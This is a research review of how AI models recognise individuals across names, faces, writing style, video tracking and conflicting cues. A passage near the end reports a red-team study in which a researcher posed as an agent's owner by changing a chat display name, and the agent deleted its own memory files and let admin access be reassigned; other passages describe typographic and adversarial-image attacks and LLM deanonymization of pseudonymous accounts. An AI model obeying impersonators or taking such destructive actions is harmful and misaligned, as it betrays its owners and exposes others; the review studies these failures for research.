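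These figures come from facts about all kinds of subjects, not only people, and real training data may well state a popular fact in both directions, so the test is less strict than the one with invented biographies. Small models trained on a fact in one direction still tend to fail to recall it in the other. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, raised a one-billion-parameter model's success rate from near zero to 50% by changing its training data, which suggests that the failure is not built into this type of network.

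### Names or individuals?

Current language models do not organise what they know about people strictly by name. If they did, they would merge namesakes however much they were told about them. The larger models separate two people with identical names once they have the relevant facts, and even Llama-2, released in 2023, mostly kept people who share a name apart in its activations. Strong models can also usually reach the right answer from a description, so the name does not seem to be the only cue they can use to retrieve what they know about someone.

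Models still identify people mainly by name, though, and rely on the name more when they have less other information. Their answers can change with the alias used for an entity, and the small model merged people it had already told apart. Language models plausibly have something like a hidden variable for each person, but one that is much more reliable for well-documented people than for obscure ones. If someone appears in only a few documents, a model may have learned little that could distinguish them from a more famous person of the same name.

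The case is weakest on stored knowledge. In Chen and Zhang's test the facts were in the prompt, so the models could compare them directly. They might do this perfectly and still have blended two namesakes during training, in the way that Wang and Sun's equation suggests. A new version of the invented biographies could settle this. Some pairs of people would share a full name, others would appear under two names, and the questions would include just enough detail to show who was meant. If a model organises facts by name, it will mix up the namesakes' employers and fail to find a fact under one name that it learned under the other.

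Even a model that passed would leave open what it takes an individual to be, since namesakes differ in body, history and mind alike.

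## Can models follow a person's history or habits of mind when the surface changes?

Someone who changes clothes or takes a new name still follows a continuous path through space and time and usually keeps the same memories and habits. A model that tracked either the path or the memories and habits could still recognise that person. The ratings given earlier predict that models will seldom track either, except within a continuous video shot.

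### Dancers in matching costumes

A multi-object tracker finds the people in each frame of a video, then links each one to the same person in the next frame. It can link them by appearance, position or predicted movement. *DanceTrack* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2021) introduced a set of 100 videos, mostly of group dances, in which the performers wear similar or identical costumes and often cross in front of each other. It compared trackers on these videos and on MOT17, a standard set of 14 pedestrian videos.

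The main score, HOTA, is roughly the geometric mean of a detection score (how well the tracker finds people) and an association score (how well it links them across frames). All three scores run from 0 to 100.

| Tracker | HOTA, MOT17 | HOTA, DanceTrack | Association, MOT17 | Association, DanceTrack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairMOT | 59.3 | 39.7 | 58.0 | 23.8 |
| ByteTrack | 63.1 | 47.7 | 62.0 | 32.1 |
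| QDTrack | 53.9 | 54.2 | 52.7 | 36.8 |
| OC-SORT | 63.2 | 55.1 | 63.2 | 38.3 |

Every tracker detected people better on DanceTrack than on MOT17, so the losses come entirely from linking. QDTrack's overall score doesn't show its loss because better detection offsets it. QDTrack links people by appearance and OC-SORT only by motion, yet their association scores on DanceTrack differ by just 1.5 points. Matching costumes probably leave some usable differences in hair, face and build.

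Sun and colleagues then supplied perfect boxes around the people, so the only remaining task was to link the boxes across frames. On MOT17, a rule that matches each box to the one it overlaps most in the next frame scored 98.1, and appearance alone scored 93.3. On DanceTrack, the same methods scored 72.8 and 68.0. Combining overlap, appearance and a model of straight-line motion lowered the DanceTrack score to 59.7.

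The overlap rule is the simplest way to use the causal cue, and in ordinary video it works better than appearance. It fails when dancers cross, because the nearest box may belong to somebody else. Following a dancer through a crossing requires some knowledge of how people move. When the trackers also had to detect the people, a learned model of motion scored 51.6 on DanceTrack, compared with 44.7 for overlap alone.

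In most of these systems, engineers decided how to combine the cues, so the scores show which cue is informative but are weak evidence of which one a network would rely on. The tracker in *NOOUGAT* (2025) instead learns how much weight to give each cue. On DanceTrack, a version that used only appearance did worse than one that used only box coordinates and the time between boxes.

Newer trackers have nearly closed the gap between MOT17 and DanceTrack in the overall score, HOTA. The tracker in *Hypergraph-State Collaborative Reasoning for Multi-Object Tracking* (2026) reached 66.9 on MOT17 and 65.7 on DanceTrack. In experiments for the survey *Tracking-by-detection in Multi-object Tracking* (2026), the best linking method scored 69.35 on MOT17 and 63.27 on DanceTrack. Linking on DanceTrack is worse than these scores suggest, because detection is much easier there. *The generator is the tracker*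 (2026) puts the detection score of specialised trackers on DanceTrack at about 80. A HOTA of 65.7 then implies an association score of about 54 (65.7² / 80), which is still below ByteTrack's 62.0 on MOT17.

Training helps trackers link people. *ARC-SORT* (2026) reports association scores of 59 to 60 on DanceTrack for systems trained to do this, against 48.2 for its own tracker, which involves no training. Better use of motion also helps, mainly where appearance fails. *SAMOFT* (2026) describes an addition to existing trackers that follows image regions and pixel motion. This addition raised OC-SORT's score by 9.2 points on DanceTrack and by 0.8 on MOT17.

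*The generator is the tracker* instead uses a generative model to paint each person in a colour that should stay the same throughout the video. The model scored 44.1 for association on DanceTrack, higher than any tracker in the original comparison, but only 37.6 for detection. The association score counts only people the tracker has found, so a tracker that misses the hardest cases may seem better at linking than it is.

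### The shell game

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images and videos, do much worse than specialised trackers when appearance doesn't help. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (Liu and Lee, 2026) first examined clips from an existing benchmark in which someone hides a ball under a cup and shuffles the cups. Gemini-3-Pro found the ball in 80% of the clips, but many of those clips showed transparent or distinctive cups. On the 65 clips with three identical, opaque cups and at least one swap, it scored 31%, compared with 33% for guessing.

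Liu and Lee then generated videos in which three identical cups or cards swap places five times. Between consecutive frames, no object moves more than half the smallest distance between objects, so its path always determines the answer. Every model they tested scored close to chance. Most could find the ball if nothing moved, but a single swap reduced their accuracy sharply.

Some mathematics explains why appearance is the easier cue. Let πₜ be the rearrangement of the objects between frame t and the next. The arrangement after T steps is

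π = π_(T−1) ∘ … ∘ π₁ ∘ π₀

so a model has to combine every step in the right order. If each object looks different, the model can compare the first frame with the last and ignore everything in between. Liu and Lee prove that, for five or more identical objects, the tracking problem is among the hardest in a complexity class called NC¹. On a widely held conjecture, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't solve such problems for videos of every length unless it writes out intermediate steps. The proof does not cover three cups, for which a shortcut may exist, but training a model on the answers alone did not teach it the game either.

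Having the model write out the steps did work. Molmo2, which can report an object's position over time, scored near chance when it answered directly. After Liu and Lee fine-tuned it to write out the object's trajectory before answering, its accuracy rose above 90%. The fine-tuning data contained only text, so it can't have taught the model to see movement. Molmo2 could evidently follow the object already, but did not use this ability when it answered directly.

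### Characters in a story

Text usually mentions a character now and then and seldom shows their movements continuously. A model has to attach each new fact to the right character, which researchers call binding. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) summarises earlier work reporting that models tag each item with its place in the order of mention and later use the tag to retrieve whatever belongs with it.

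*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) found that order is only one of three mechanisms models use to retrieve a fact from a text. Suppose a model reads that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and is then asked what Tim loves. It could reach the answer, "tea", by position (the fourth clause), by word (the clause containing "Tim"), or by a direct pointer to "tea" that an earlier layer has prepared.

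To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used a second text, in which Joe loves ale, Ann pie, Pete jam and Tim tea, and the question is about Ann. They copied the activations at the end of this text into the model while it was processing the first one. The answer then depends on what the activations carried:

| Mechanism | What the copied activations carry | Answer in the first text |
|---|---|---|
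| Position | The second clause | Jam |
| Word | The clause about Ann | Ale |
| Direct pointer | The word "pie" | Pie |

This is a cue-conflict test inside the network. In lists of 20 clauses, position determined the answer only near the beginning and the end. In the middle it accounted for about 20% of the answers, and many of the other answers came from neighbouring clauses. The word mechanism and the pointer mattered more there, and word order affected which one the model used. In "Tim loves tea", the model reads "Tim" first, so it can store "Tim" alongside "tea" but can't go back and store "tea" alongside "Tim". The model can therefore use the word mechanism to answer what Tim loves, but it needs the pointer to answer who loves tea.

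Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the mechanisms in a formula that gives clause i the score

Yᵢ = w_pos · N(i | i_P, σ²) + w_lex · 1{i = i_L} + w_ref · 1{i = i_R}

i_P, i_L and i_R are the clauses that position, word and pointer pick out. N is a bell curve centred on i_P and widest for clauses in the middle of the list, and 1{…} equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The weights w_lex and w_ref also vary with the clause. The formula's predictions matched a small model's behaviour with a score of 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. A version using only position scored 0.44, worse than the 0.50 for treating all clauses alike.

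Each mechanism fails under different conditions. Position becomes imprecise in the middle of a long list. The word mechanism can't retrieve anything that comes before the word the question uses, and its influence declined as the researchers added filler text between the clauses. With 10,000 tokens of filler, position was nearly useless for the first half of the list, apart from the first clause. The pointer fails if the text doesn't contain the word it points to.

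None of these mechanisms follows a character's path through the events of a story. Position and pointers concern the text, and the word mechanism uses the name. The names within each list were all different, so the experiments don't show what happens when two characters share a name. In a story where Ana and her copy are both called "Ana", the word mechanism alone could not tell them apart, though position could in principle.

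Language models nevertheless keep track of ordinary stories very well. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, tested models and 48 people on where things were and how they had changed in natural narratives. Models with only 410 million parameters matched the human participants, and current models far exceeded them. People did worse on more complicated stories but not on longer ones.

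### Topic as the clothing of text

Researchers test whether models can recognise habits of thought and expression by having them identify who wrote a text, or whether two texts have the same author. Writers differ in their choice of common words, punctuation and sentence length, but also in their subjects. A theatre critic's reviews often use the word "theatre", which helps a model recognise them. That cue stops helping when the critic writes about football, just as clothing stops helping a model recognise a person in images when the person changes clothes.

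*Authorship identification under domain shift* (Wang, 2026) surveys experiments that separate style from topic. In one, Bischoff and colleagues swapped the subjects of fan-fiction writers, so that each author's test stories were set in a fictional world that the classifier had never seen that author write about. Accuracy fell from 100% to 44.6% for a classifier based on three-character sequences, and from 98.9% to 67.4% for another type. The loss shrank to less than four points when the researchers included a few swapped stories in the training data and replaced less frequent words with placeholders. The swapped stories are separating cases, but the placeholders also contributed to the improvement.

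Holding the topic fixed also shows that models depend on it. Wegmann and colleagues trained a model to judge whether two Reddit texts had the same author. Its score was how often it ranked a random same-author pair above a random different-author pair, so guessing would give 0.5. The model scored 0.79 when texts by different authors could come from anywhere, and 0.58 when they came from the same conversation. Tests meant to exclude topic may not do so. On one benchmark labelled "cross-topic", a model that used only content words scored 0.95.

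A person's style can still be recognisable when the subject changes. Mikros and Argiri studied two Greek journalists who both wrote about culture and politics. When they restricted a classifier to 22 measures that carry little information about topic, its accuracy at recognising the topic fell from 79.5% to 49%, which is about chance, but its accuracy at recognising the author fell only from 96% to 93%. Choosing between two authors is easy, but Goldstein-Stewart and colleagues obtained a similar result with 21 students who each wrote on six topics in six genres. Accuracy at recognising the author was 94% when the topic was missing from the training data and 82% when the genre was missing.

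As with outfits, varied training data make models less dependent on the easier cue. When Sapkota and colleagues trained on several topics instead of one, with the same number of documents per author, accuracy on a new topic rose from 18.84% to 26.35% in one set of texts. Fincke and Boschee (2024), in *Separating Style from Substance*, chose and ordered their training data to discourage reliance on topic, and improved recognition across genres by a relative 62.7%. However, pretraining on general text doesn't guarantee a good representation of style. In *The Topic Confusion Task* (2021), simple counts of word sequences outperformed representations from the pretrained language models BERT and RoBERTa when the topic changed.

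Habits also drift over a lifetime. For six nineteenth-century French novelists, a model's average estimated probability that two works shared an author fell from 0.949 for works published at most a year apart to 0.811 for works fifteen years apart. Researchers disagree about what such models detect. Grieve argues that authors differ mainly in register, the variety of language suited to a situation. For example, one newspaper columnist tells stories while another sets out arguments. If Grieve is right, a model that recognises a writer's columns may not recognise the same writer's private letters.

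### Naming an author from one text

Large language models can link a person's writings across accounts. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) used them to match pseudonymous accounts by the content of their posts. At best, the models found 68% of the true matches, and 90% of the matches they proposed were correct. The best older method found almost none. Some of the people in the data were probably easier to identify than most. The models could also use interests, personal details and writing style together, so the result doesn't show that they can recognise someone from style alone.

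In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked models to identify the author of a single text, with no web access and no list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the writer of 55% of 15,136 anonymous peer reviews for a 2020 machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor their authors' names had been public, so the model can't have memorised the answers.

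Two experiments help separate content from style. In the first, Claude Opus 5.5 named an author of 12% of 34 recent papers when given five keywords, 53% when given the title and abstract, and 76% when given the full text. The comparison is inexact because the instructions for the first two conditions asked who works on the problem rather than who wrote the paper. Even so, the subject alone was often enough to identify an author.

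In the second experiment, a language model rewrote texts to disguise their style while keeping their content. Accuracy on one set of peer reviews fell from about 41% to about 15%, so style had contributed a good deal. On papers, Opus 5.5's accuracy fell only from 34.7% to 31.4%, probably because a paper's subject and references already narrow the possible authors to a few people.

Recognition depends heavily on how familiar the writer is to the model. Fable 5.2 named 76% of the conference reviewers it rated most familiar and none of those it rated unknown. On Reddit accounts it rated a little familiar, accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning effort to 38% at the highest. On accounts it rated very familiar, accuracy stayed at almost 90%. A test at low effort can therefore underestimate a model's ability to recognize a writer.

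Style can also mislead a model, because someone else can copy it. Desai and colleagues had Opus 5.5 write comments in the style of particular Reddit users, then asked the same model who had written them. For 74 of the 166 users whom the model was familiar with and could recognise from real comments, it attributed at least one of two imitations to the imitated user. The researchers had prompted it to name a human author, which may have encouraged the mistake.

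Writing style is only part of a person's psychology, and models reproduce opinions less well. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) cites 19 studies by Peng and colleagues of "digital twins", language models that imitate a particular person. Each twin had access to more than 500 of the person's answers, but its answers to new questions had an average correlation of only 0.20 with the person's.

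### A person without a name

A model can also identify a person from a description of their life. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) prompted Llama 3.3 70B with up to 32 questions and answers in which an unnamed speaker gave biographical facts in the first person. The facts fitted one of 15 characters, ten of them historical figures, and the model was not trained on them. The researchers then asked the model about its name, birthplace, era, occupation and the most important person in its life. The more facts the prompt contained, the more often the model answered as the character.

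The character also affected how the model processed claims the prompt had never mentioned. Sturgeon and colleagues trained a probe to tell true statements from false ones using the model's activations. They applied it to false statements the character would have believed and to false ones on the same topics that the character would have rejected. For Charles Darwin, the first group included the claim that a "luminiferous aether" transmits light.

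With 32 facts in the prompt, the probe's score for the believed falsehoods shifted by 0.46 relative to its score for the rejected ones. A prompt that named and described the character produced a shift of 0.86. Neither neutral facts nor biographical facts drawn from several different characters had this effect.

The facts therefore had to fit together as one life. We would expect this if the model has a hidden variable for the person, because the description would identify the individual, who is linked to a name and beliefs that the description left out. A model that could look up facts about a person only by name would not behave this way.

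But if a set of descriptions can activate a concept, that concept may apply to anyone who fits the descriptions. Ana and her copy remember the same childhood, so a list of facts about it would describe both equally well. Five of the 15 characters were general types from a historical period, so the same process may pick out a kind of speaker as easily as an individual. The model already knew about the historical figures, so we don't know whether it could build a concept of a new person from a list of facts. The change was also shallow, in that the model still mostly represented the character's false beliefs as false.

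### Do the less available cues lose?

Models usually rely on the more available cue, but causal and psychological cues each vary too much in availability to be given a single rating. A person's position in the next frame is easy to extract, and in ordinary video it predicts identity better than appearance does. Following a person through a crossing or a series of swaps takes many steps, and general models fail at it. The earlier table should have rated these two causal cues separately. Among psychological cues, a model can recognise a specialist's interests from an abstract, but it needs more evidence to recognise a prose style, and opinions seem hardest for it to predict.

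Most of these experiments remove the easier cue, so they measure how well a model performs without it. The fan-fiction experiment comes closest to showing which cue a model relies on when both are available, because the writers kept their style while their subjects changed. The tracking studies include no equivalent, but researchers could create one by editing a video so that two dancers swap costumes in full view. A tracker that follows movement would stay with each dancer, while one that follows appearance would switch.

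The tests of ability are also weak evidence of what models do by default. Molmo2 could follow an object but didn't until fine-tuning made it write out the path. In the authorship experiments, researchers asked models directly who had written the text. A model that can answer this question might still fail to notice when a different person takes over an account mid-conversation, unannounced.

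## What happens when a name, a face and an account disagree?

A cue-conflict test is the most direct way to find out which cue a model relies on. If a photograph shows one woman and its caption names another, the model's answer indicates which cue influenced it more. Such conflicts are also the nearest real equivalent of Ana's case, in which the name belongs to the copy and the face to the original.

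### One unit for a photograph, a drawing and a name

In 2005, neuroscientists reported a neuron in a human brain that responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, sketches of her and her written name. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes similar units in CLIP, which has an image network and a text network trained to match pictures from the internet with their captions. Some units in the image network respond to one public figure or fictional character in several forms. A Spider-Man unit, for example, responds to photographs of the costume, comic-book drawings and a picture of the word "spider".

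The Obama neuron in a text model might have been responding to the man or only to a standardized form of his name. A CLIP unit that responds to both a face and a name can't be responding to spelling alone, but it isn't limited to one individual either. Goh and colleagues labelled about 650 images that activated a Donald Trump unit to different degrees. More than 90% of the images that activated it most strongly were related to Trump. The unit responded more weakly to his associates Mike Pence and Steve Bannon, and to "Make America Great Again" hats. The researchers compare such a unit to a landscape of associations in which the person is the tallest peak. CLIP represents most of the people it recognises with a combination of units rather than a unit of their own.

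### When the label is wrong

If a unit responds both to a thing and to its written name, the word can have the same effect as the thing. Goh and colleagues printed a word in eight places on each of 1,000 photographs and counted how often the top answer of a classifier built on CLIP changed to match. "Trash" changed the answer to waste container for 95.4% of the photographs, "shark" changed it to great white shark for 62.2%, and "meow" changed it to Siamese cat for 46.5%. The words altered only about 8% of the pixels. OpenAI, which built CLIP, reported that photographs of handwritten labels could often cause errors too.

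A cue that covers more pixels is therefore not always more available. A printed word looks much the same in every picture, while dogs vary a great deal, so the word is probably easier to extract once a network has learned to read.

Newer models still have this weakness, though some have less of it. *SCAM* (2025) compared photographs containing misleading labels with versions without the text. The labels significantly reduced the accuracy of CLIP-like models and of models that answer questions about images, but the reduction was smaller when the image network fed into a larger language model. Many current vision-language models use CLIP to process images, and *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) reports that irrelevant text still biases CLIP's representations towards the text's meaning. Adjusting the circuits responsible made the models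 more accurate without further training.

*Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) describes a version of the Stroop test, in which a colour word appears in ink of another colour. Across the models tested, answers matched the word more often than the ink colour. These experiments all concern objects and colours. An equivalent test for identity would use a photograph of a well-known person wearing someone else's name badge.

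### Faces generated from names

Image generators can be tested in the opposite direction, because they receive a name and produce a face. *NAMESAKES* (Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested four generators on the names of 1,269 public figures, from celebrities to little-known figures, and on an altered version of each name, such as "Jolie Fuster" for Jodie Foster. A generator that has memorized the person's face will draw it; otherwise it will invent a plausible face from the gender, age and ethnic background that the name suggests.

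Alper and colleagues developed a way to distinguish remembered faces from invented ones without a photograph of the person. Each generator made four pictures per name from different random starting points. A face-recognition network then turned each face into a list of numbers eᵢ of length 1. If ē is the average of these lists and k is the number of pictures, the dispersion of the faces is

δ = (1/k) · Σ ‖eᵢ − ē‖²

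Dispersion is 0 for four identical faces and 0.75 for four faces whose lists of numbers are at right angles to each other. If a generator has memorized a person's face, a new starting point may change the pose or lighting, but the face stays much the same. If it has learned only demographic associations, thousands of faces fit them, so each starting point tends to produce a different person.

Another measure compares the average face for one name with the average faces for all the other names. Unfamiliar names with similar associations have nearly the same average face, while a remembered person's average face is distinctive.

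The researchers combined the two measures to separate real names from altered ones. The scores below are the probability that a randomly chosen real name ranks above a randomly chosen altered one, so guessing would give 0.5:

| Generator | All names | More famous half | Less famous half |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL-Base | 0.859 | 0.947 | 0.760 |
| SDXL-Turbo | 0.772 | 0.835 | 0.650 |
| Flux1-Dev | 0.781 | 0.888 | 0.639 |
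| Flux1-Schnell | 0.785 | 0.844 | 0.681 |

For the least famous tenth, the scores were between 0.41 and 0.56, close to guessing. We would expect this if the generators had learned none of these faces, since an obscure real name would then be no different from an invented one. Fame also correlated with how closely the generated faces resembled the real person (0.36 to 0.53).

A generator with little variety may draw the same invented face every time, so consistency does not prove memory. Alper and colleagues suggest this as one reason dispersion was less informative for three of the generators. Dispersion explained 55% of the variation in resemblance for SDXL-Base, but only 14% for Flux1-Schnell. Adding the comparison between names raised these figures to 58% and 33%.

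For famous people, changing a few letters was usually enough to break the link between name and face. In the text models described earlier, most misspellings of Obama's name still activated the same neuron. The difference may be because the altered names are built from other real names, so "Jolie Fuster" reads as a different woman rather than a typing error. The study doesn't consider name changes and, unlike the tests of namesakes in text, doesn't test public figures who share a name. It therefore can't show whether a model links a remembered face to the name or to the individual.

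### A famous photograph with a new face

For *Mandela-Bench*, Bao, Gao and colleagues (2026) took 132 well-known photographs of public figures and replaced each figure's face with a computer-generated one, so that the face conflicted with everything around it. In an edited picture of John F. Kennedy, the face belongs to no real person, but the setting, clothes and pose come from a famous photograph of him.

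When the researchers asked who was in the pictures, six of the 36 models named the erased person at least half the time, and the highest rate was 72.7%. The question may have encouraged this, since it gave no hint that anyone had altered the picture. But when asked whether a picture was authentic, half of the models still named the erased person and called the picture authentic in the same answer on at least a quarter of the items. GPT-5.6 did this on 19.7% of the items and Gemini-3.8-Flash on 32.6%.

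Failure to tell the faces apart explains only some of these errors. Bao and colleagues also showed the models the original face and the replacement on their own, and asked whether each was the named person. The open-weight model Kimi-K3 told the two apart in 55 of 119 cases, but still judged the full photograph authentic in 63.6% of those 55. Gemini-3.8-Flash told them apart in 81 cases and accepted the full photograph in 29.6% of them. The face was the same in both tests, so the rest of the picture changed the answer.

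Relying on the scene is sensible in ordinary data because a famous photograph nearly always shows the same person, and the scene covers far more of the picture than the face does. The scene had much less influence when the new face belonged to another celebrity. Kimi-K3 detected 70.5% of these swaps, but only 30.3% of swaps with an unknown face. Unlike an unknown face, a celebrity's face suggests a competing name as well as failing to match the original person.

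Captions had less effect than the scene. In a separate set of 145 photographs, the researchers had added a famous person who could not have been there, away from the main figure. They compared the full picture, the full picture with a true caption giving the event and date, and a crop with the same caption. The crop kept the added person but removed the familiar composition. The table gives the average of the models' accuracy on edited and on genuine pictures:

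| Model | Full picture | Full picture and caption | Crop and caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 78.9% | 75.2% | 79.1% |
| GPT-5.6 | 69.2% | 71.5% | 76.8% |
| Kimi-K3 | 64.4% | 61.4% | 74.6% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 59.0% | 58.7% | 76.3% |

The caption helped much more once the models could no longer recognise the scene. Gemini-3.8-Flash gained almost nothing overall, because it also rejected more of the genuine crops.

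The researchers then used captions that named a different event from the same era, and so implied different people. Gemini-3.8-Flash called 93.8% of the edited pictures fake, but also 80.6% of the genuine ones. GPT-5.6's results were similar. The conflicting captions made both models more likely to call a picture fake, whether or not it was edited, but no better at identifying who didn't belong in it. A caption that simply gave the wrong person's name would be a cleaner test of identity.

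Deliberate attacks can also make a model detect a different face from the one people see. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, found that subtle changes to a photograph can make commercial models from 2026 confidently name someone else. Success rates ranged from 22% to 100% across six models, but these figures combine attacks on identity with attacks on content filters. A model's answer may therefore contradict the face the user sees but still match the model's internal representation of it.

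### An owner's name on a stranger's account

AI agents often can't see or hear the person writing to them, so they must work out who it is from account details. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes two weeks in which twenty researchers tried to make a group of agents misbehave. The agents had email, file access and accounts on Discord, a chat service. Each had an owner with authority over it. Discord users can change their display names but not their user IDs.

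One researcher had been asking Ash, an agent running on the model Kimi K2.5, for sensitive information about other people. Ash refused and said such requests should go to its owner, Chris. The researcher then changed their display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash noticed that the user ID hadn't changed and refused again.

The researcher then opened a private channel with Ash, still under the name "Chris", where Ash could not see the earlier conversation. Ash accepted the researcher as its owner, mainly because of the name and the tone of the messages. On the researcher's instructions, it deleted the files that held its memory and its description of its own character, and the researcher was able to reassign administrative access.

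The ID was the more reliable cue in both channels, but it is useful only if the agent has something to compare it with. In the first channel, Ash could compare it with the earlier messages. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's ID into the agent's permanent instructions, which would let the agent check it everywhere on Discord. Several researchers had tried to impersonate an owner before this attempt succeeded, so the case shows that such a failure can happen, but not how often.

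Account details can also outweigh other evidence. In another case, a researcher emailed two agents running on Claude Opus 4.6, claiming to be their owner, Andy, and saying that an impostor had taken over Andy's accounts. The agents rightly refused to believe this, but they checked by messaging the Discord account that the impostor had supposedly taken over. The researcher offered a photograph and answers to personal questions as proof, and both agents dismissed them. A real owner who had lost their account would have been refused too. But the agents were deciding whose instructions to obey, and a cautious person might also reject proof that a stranger had chosen.

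### Why the winner changes

Studies of other conflicts between text and images differ on which one models usually favour. In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (2025), researchers paired pictures of objects with false captions and asked models to report one or the other. Two of the models, InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision, did much worse at reporting the caption, so they favoured the image. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports that models tended to favour the text when an image and a sentence gave slightly different values for the same quantity. Between 39% and 78% of the answers exactly matched the midpoint of the range stated in the text.

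Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, offer an explanation that covers both results. They separate the strength of the evidence in each source from the model's bias towards that source. In a simple version of this idea, a model choosing between person A, shown in a picture, and person B, named in the caption, computes

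S = w_image · E_image − w_text · E_text

and answers A if S is positive. Each E is the strength of the evidence in bits, and each w is the model's bias. Suppose that w_image is 1.5 and w_text is 1. A blurred face worth 3 bits against a clear name worth 6 gives 4.5 − 6, so the model answers B even though it gives visual evidence more weight. A sharper face worth 5 bits gives 7.5 − 6, and the answer changes to A.

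These numbers are invented, but Barua and colleagues found that a rule with only two adjustable parameters accurately predicted models' preferences on new combinations of degraded text and images. The rule also worked for new kinds of degradation without further adjustment.

If a similar rule applies to identity, a model could change its answer in these experiments without changing how it weighs its cues. Cropping a famous photograph weakens the evidence from the scene. Moving to a new channel keeps the user ID but removes the messages that made it informative. The cue that determines the answer depends on what the model is shown, so it remains unclear whether a model that switches between cues has a single concept of a person. To predict its answer in a new case, researchers would need to vary the size of the face, the prominence of the name and the amount of shared history, and find where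 the answer changes.

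## Which cues do people use, and what does their writing say about copies?

People also learn about each other from experience in which nearly all the cues agree. How they handle the exceptions shows that a learner can learn to treat a name or a familiar appearance as evidence that may be wrong. It also matters because people write the text from which language models learn about twins, impostors, brain transplants and copies.

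*Putting your money where your self is* (Woike, Collard and Hood, 2020) recounts a famous exception from France. Arnaud du Tilh took over the name and life of Martin Guerre and lived with Guerre's wife for three years. Several villagers confirmed that he was Guerre. Then the real Guerre returned and faced him in court, which was enough to convict du Tilh, who was hanged in 1560. The villagers had relied on name and appearance, but living as Guerre had not made du Tilh the same person.

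### Two identical bears

Young children can already distinguish individuals who look the same. In *Preschoolers' use of spatiotemporal history, appearance, and proper name*, Gutheil, Gelman and colleagues (2007) showed preschoolers and adults pairs of identical-looking individuals with different histories, such as two Winnie-the-Pooh dolls. They gave one member of each pair some knowledge, then asked whether both would have it. Someone who judged identity by appearance alone would say yes. In two studies, children and adults based their judgements mainly on history, meaning each individual's own path through space and time.

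Like the two people called Oghul Qaimish, the dolls in a pair appear to be one individual, but their histories suggest they are two. The result shows that preschoolers need more than likeness to judge that two dolls are the same individual. It doesn't show how children weigh a change of appearance against a continuous path, because the dolls in a pair always looked alike.

Infants follow paths even earlier. *Motion, identity and the bias toward agency* summarises experiments in which movement outweighs appearance for both infants and adults when they watch an object for a few seconds. Appearance matters more over longer periods. An infant who relied only on paths could not recognise a toy that someone had moved while the infant slept. This matches the earlier prediction that networks trained on video will rely on paths within a shot and on appearance across recordings.

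Children also care which of two identical things is the original. *Cognitive Metaphysics* describes an experiment in which researchers asked children aged three to six to bring a favourite toy animal to a laboratory, where a machine appeared to duplicate objects. After the machine had "copied" the toy, most children chose the one they believed was their own. Some were too worried to let their toy go into the machine. Strohminger and Nichols report in *The essential moral self* (2014) that children expected the duplicate of a live hamster to have the original's physical traits but not its memories. Woike and colleagues add that naming the original hamster made children even less likely to expect its memories to transfer. A child who thinks this way would reject the premise of Ana's case, that her copy has her memories.

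At around the same age, children seem to stop relying on names as a cue to identity. *Acquiring the Impossible* describes interviews with a few children about swapping names with a brother or sister. A four-year-old thought she would also take on her sister's age, but a five-year-old and the older children thought only the names would change.

The brain becomes important to children later. Corriveau, Pasquini and Harris (2005) summarise studies by Gottfried and colleagues that used stories in which one animal's brain was moved into another's body, such as a cow's into a horse's. Between the ages of five and eight, children came to treat the brain as determining the animal's identity. Strohminger and Nichols attribute the change to learning that the brain is the seat of the mind. If they are right, learning a fact about biology can change which cue a child uses, without any experience of a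 brain transplant.

Children use more than surface cues to identify individuals, but this is limited evidence that networks will too. Unlike a network trained on separate photographs, children can follow, touch and question the individuals they learn about, and evolution may have prepared them to track objects.

### Brains, memories and morals

Experiments with adults work as cue-conflict tests because they use stories that separate the mind from the body. Strohminger and Nichols describe the best-known design, which Blok, Newman and Rips published in 2005. Jim has a car accident and needs a brain transplant. Afterwards, he either has the same mind or has lost his memories. Participants were more likely to deny that he was still Jim if he had lost his memories than if only his brain tissue had changed. Nichols and Bruno (2010), in *Intuitions about personal identity*, found a similar result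 with a story in which surgeons moved Jim's brain into another patient's body.

Nichols and Bruno tested Bernard Williams's 1970 argument that our judgements about identity depend on how someone describes a case. If two people seem to swap bodies, we tend to think each person goes with their mind. But if you learned that someone would erase your memories tomorrow and then torture you, you would probably still dread the pain, as if you expected to be there to feel it. Nichols and Bruno found that framing does affect people's judgements. When asked open, abstract questions about what survival requires, participants tended to answer in terms of psychology. They mostly still did so after reading a concrete case that gave them conflicting intuitions about memory, which Nichols and Bruno regard as some support for the psychological view.

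Strohminger and Nichols asked which part of the mind matters most. They gave 148 Americans one of five versions of Jim's story, in which he receives a partial brain transplant and may lose one mental capacity. Participants rated the statement that he was still Jim from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree):

| What Jim lost | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.3 |
| The ability to recognise objects | 2.7 |
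| Memories of his own life | 3.7 |
| His desires | 3.7 |
| His moral conscience | 4.8 |

The average rating passed the neutral midpoint of 4 only when Jim lost his conscience. When he lost his memories, participants were less sure that he was still Jim, but on average they leaned slightly towards saying he was.

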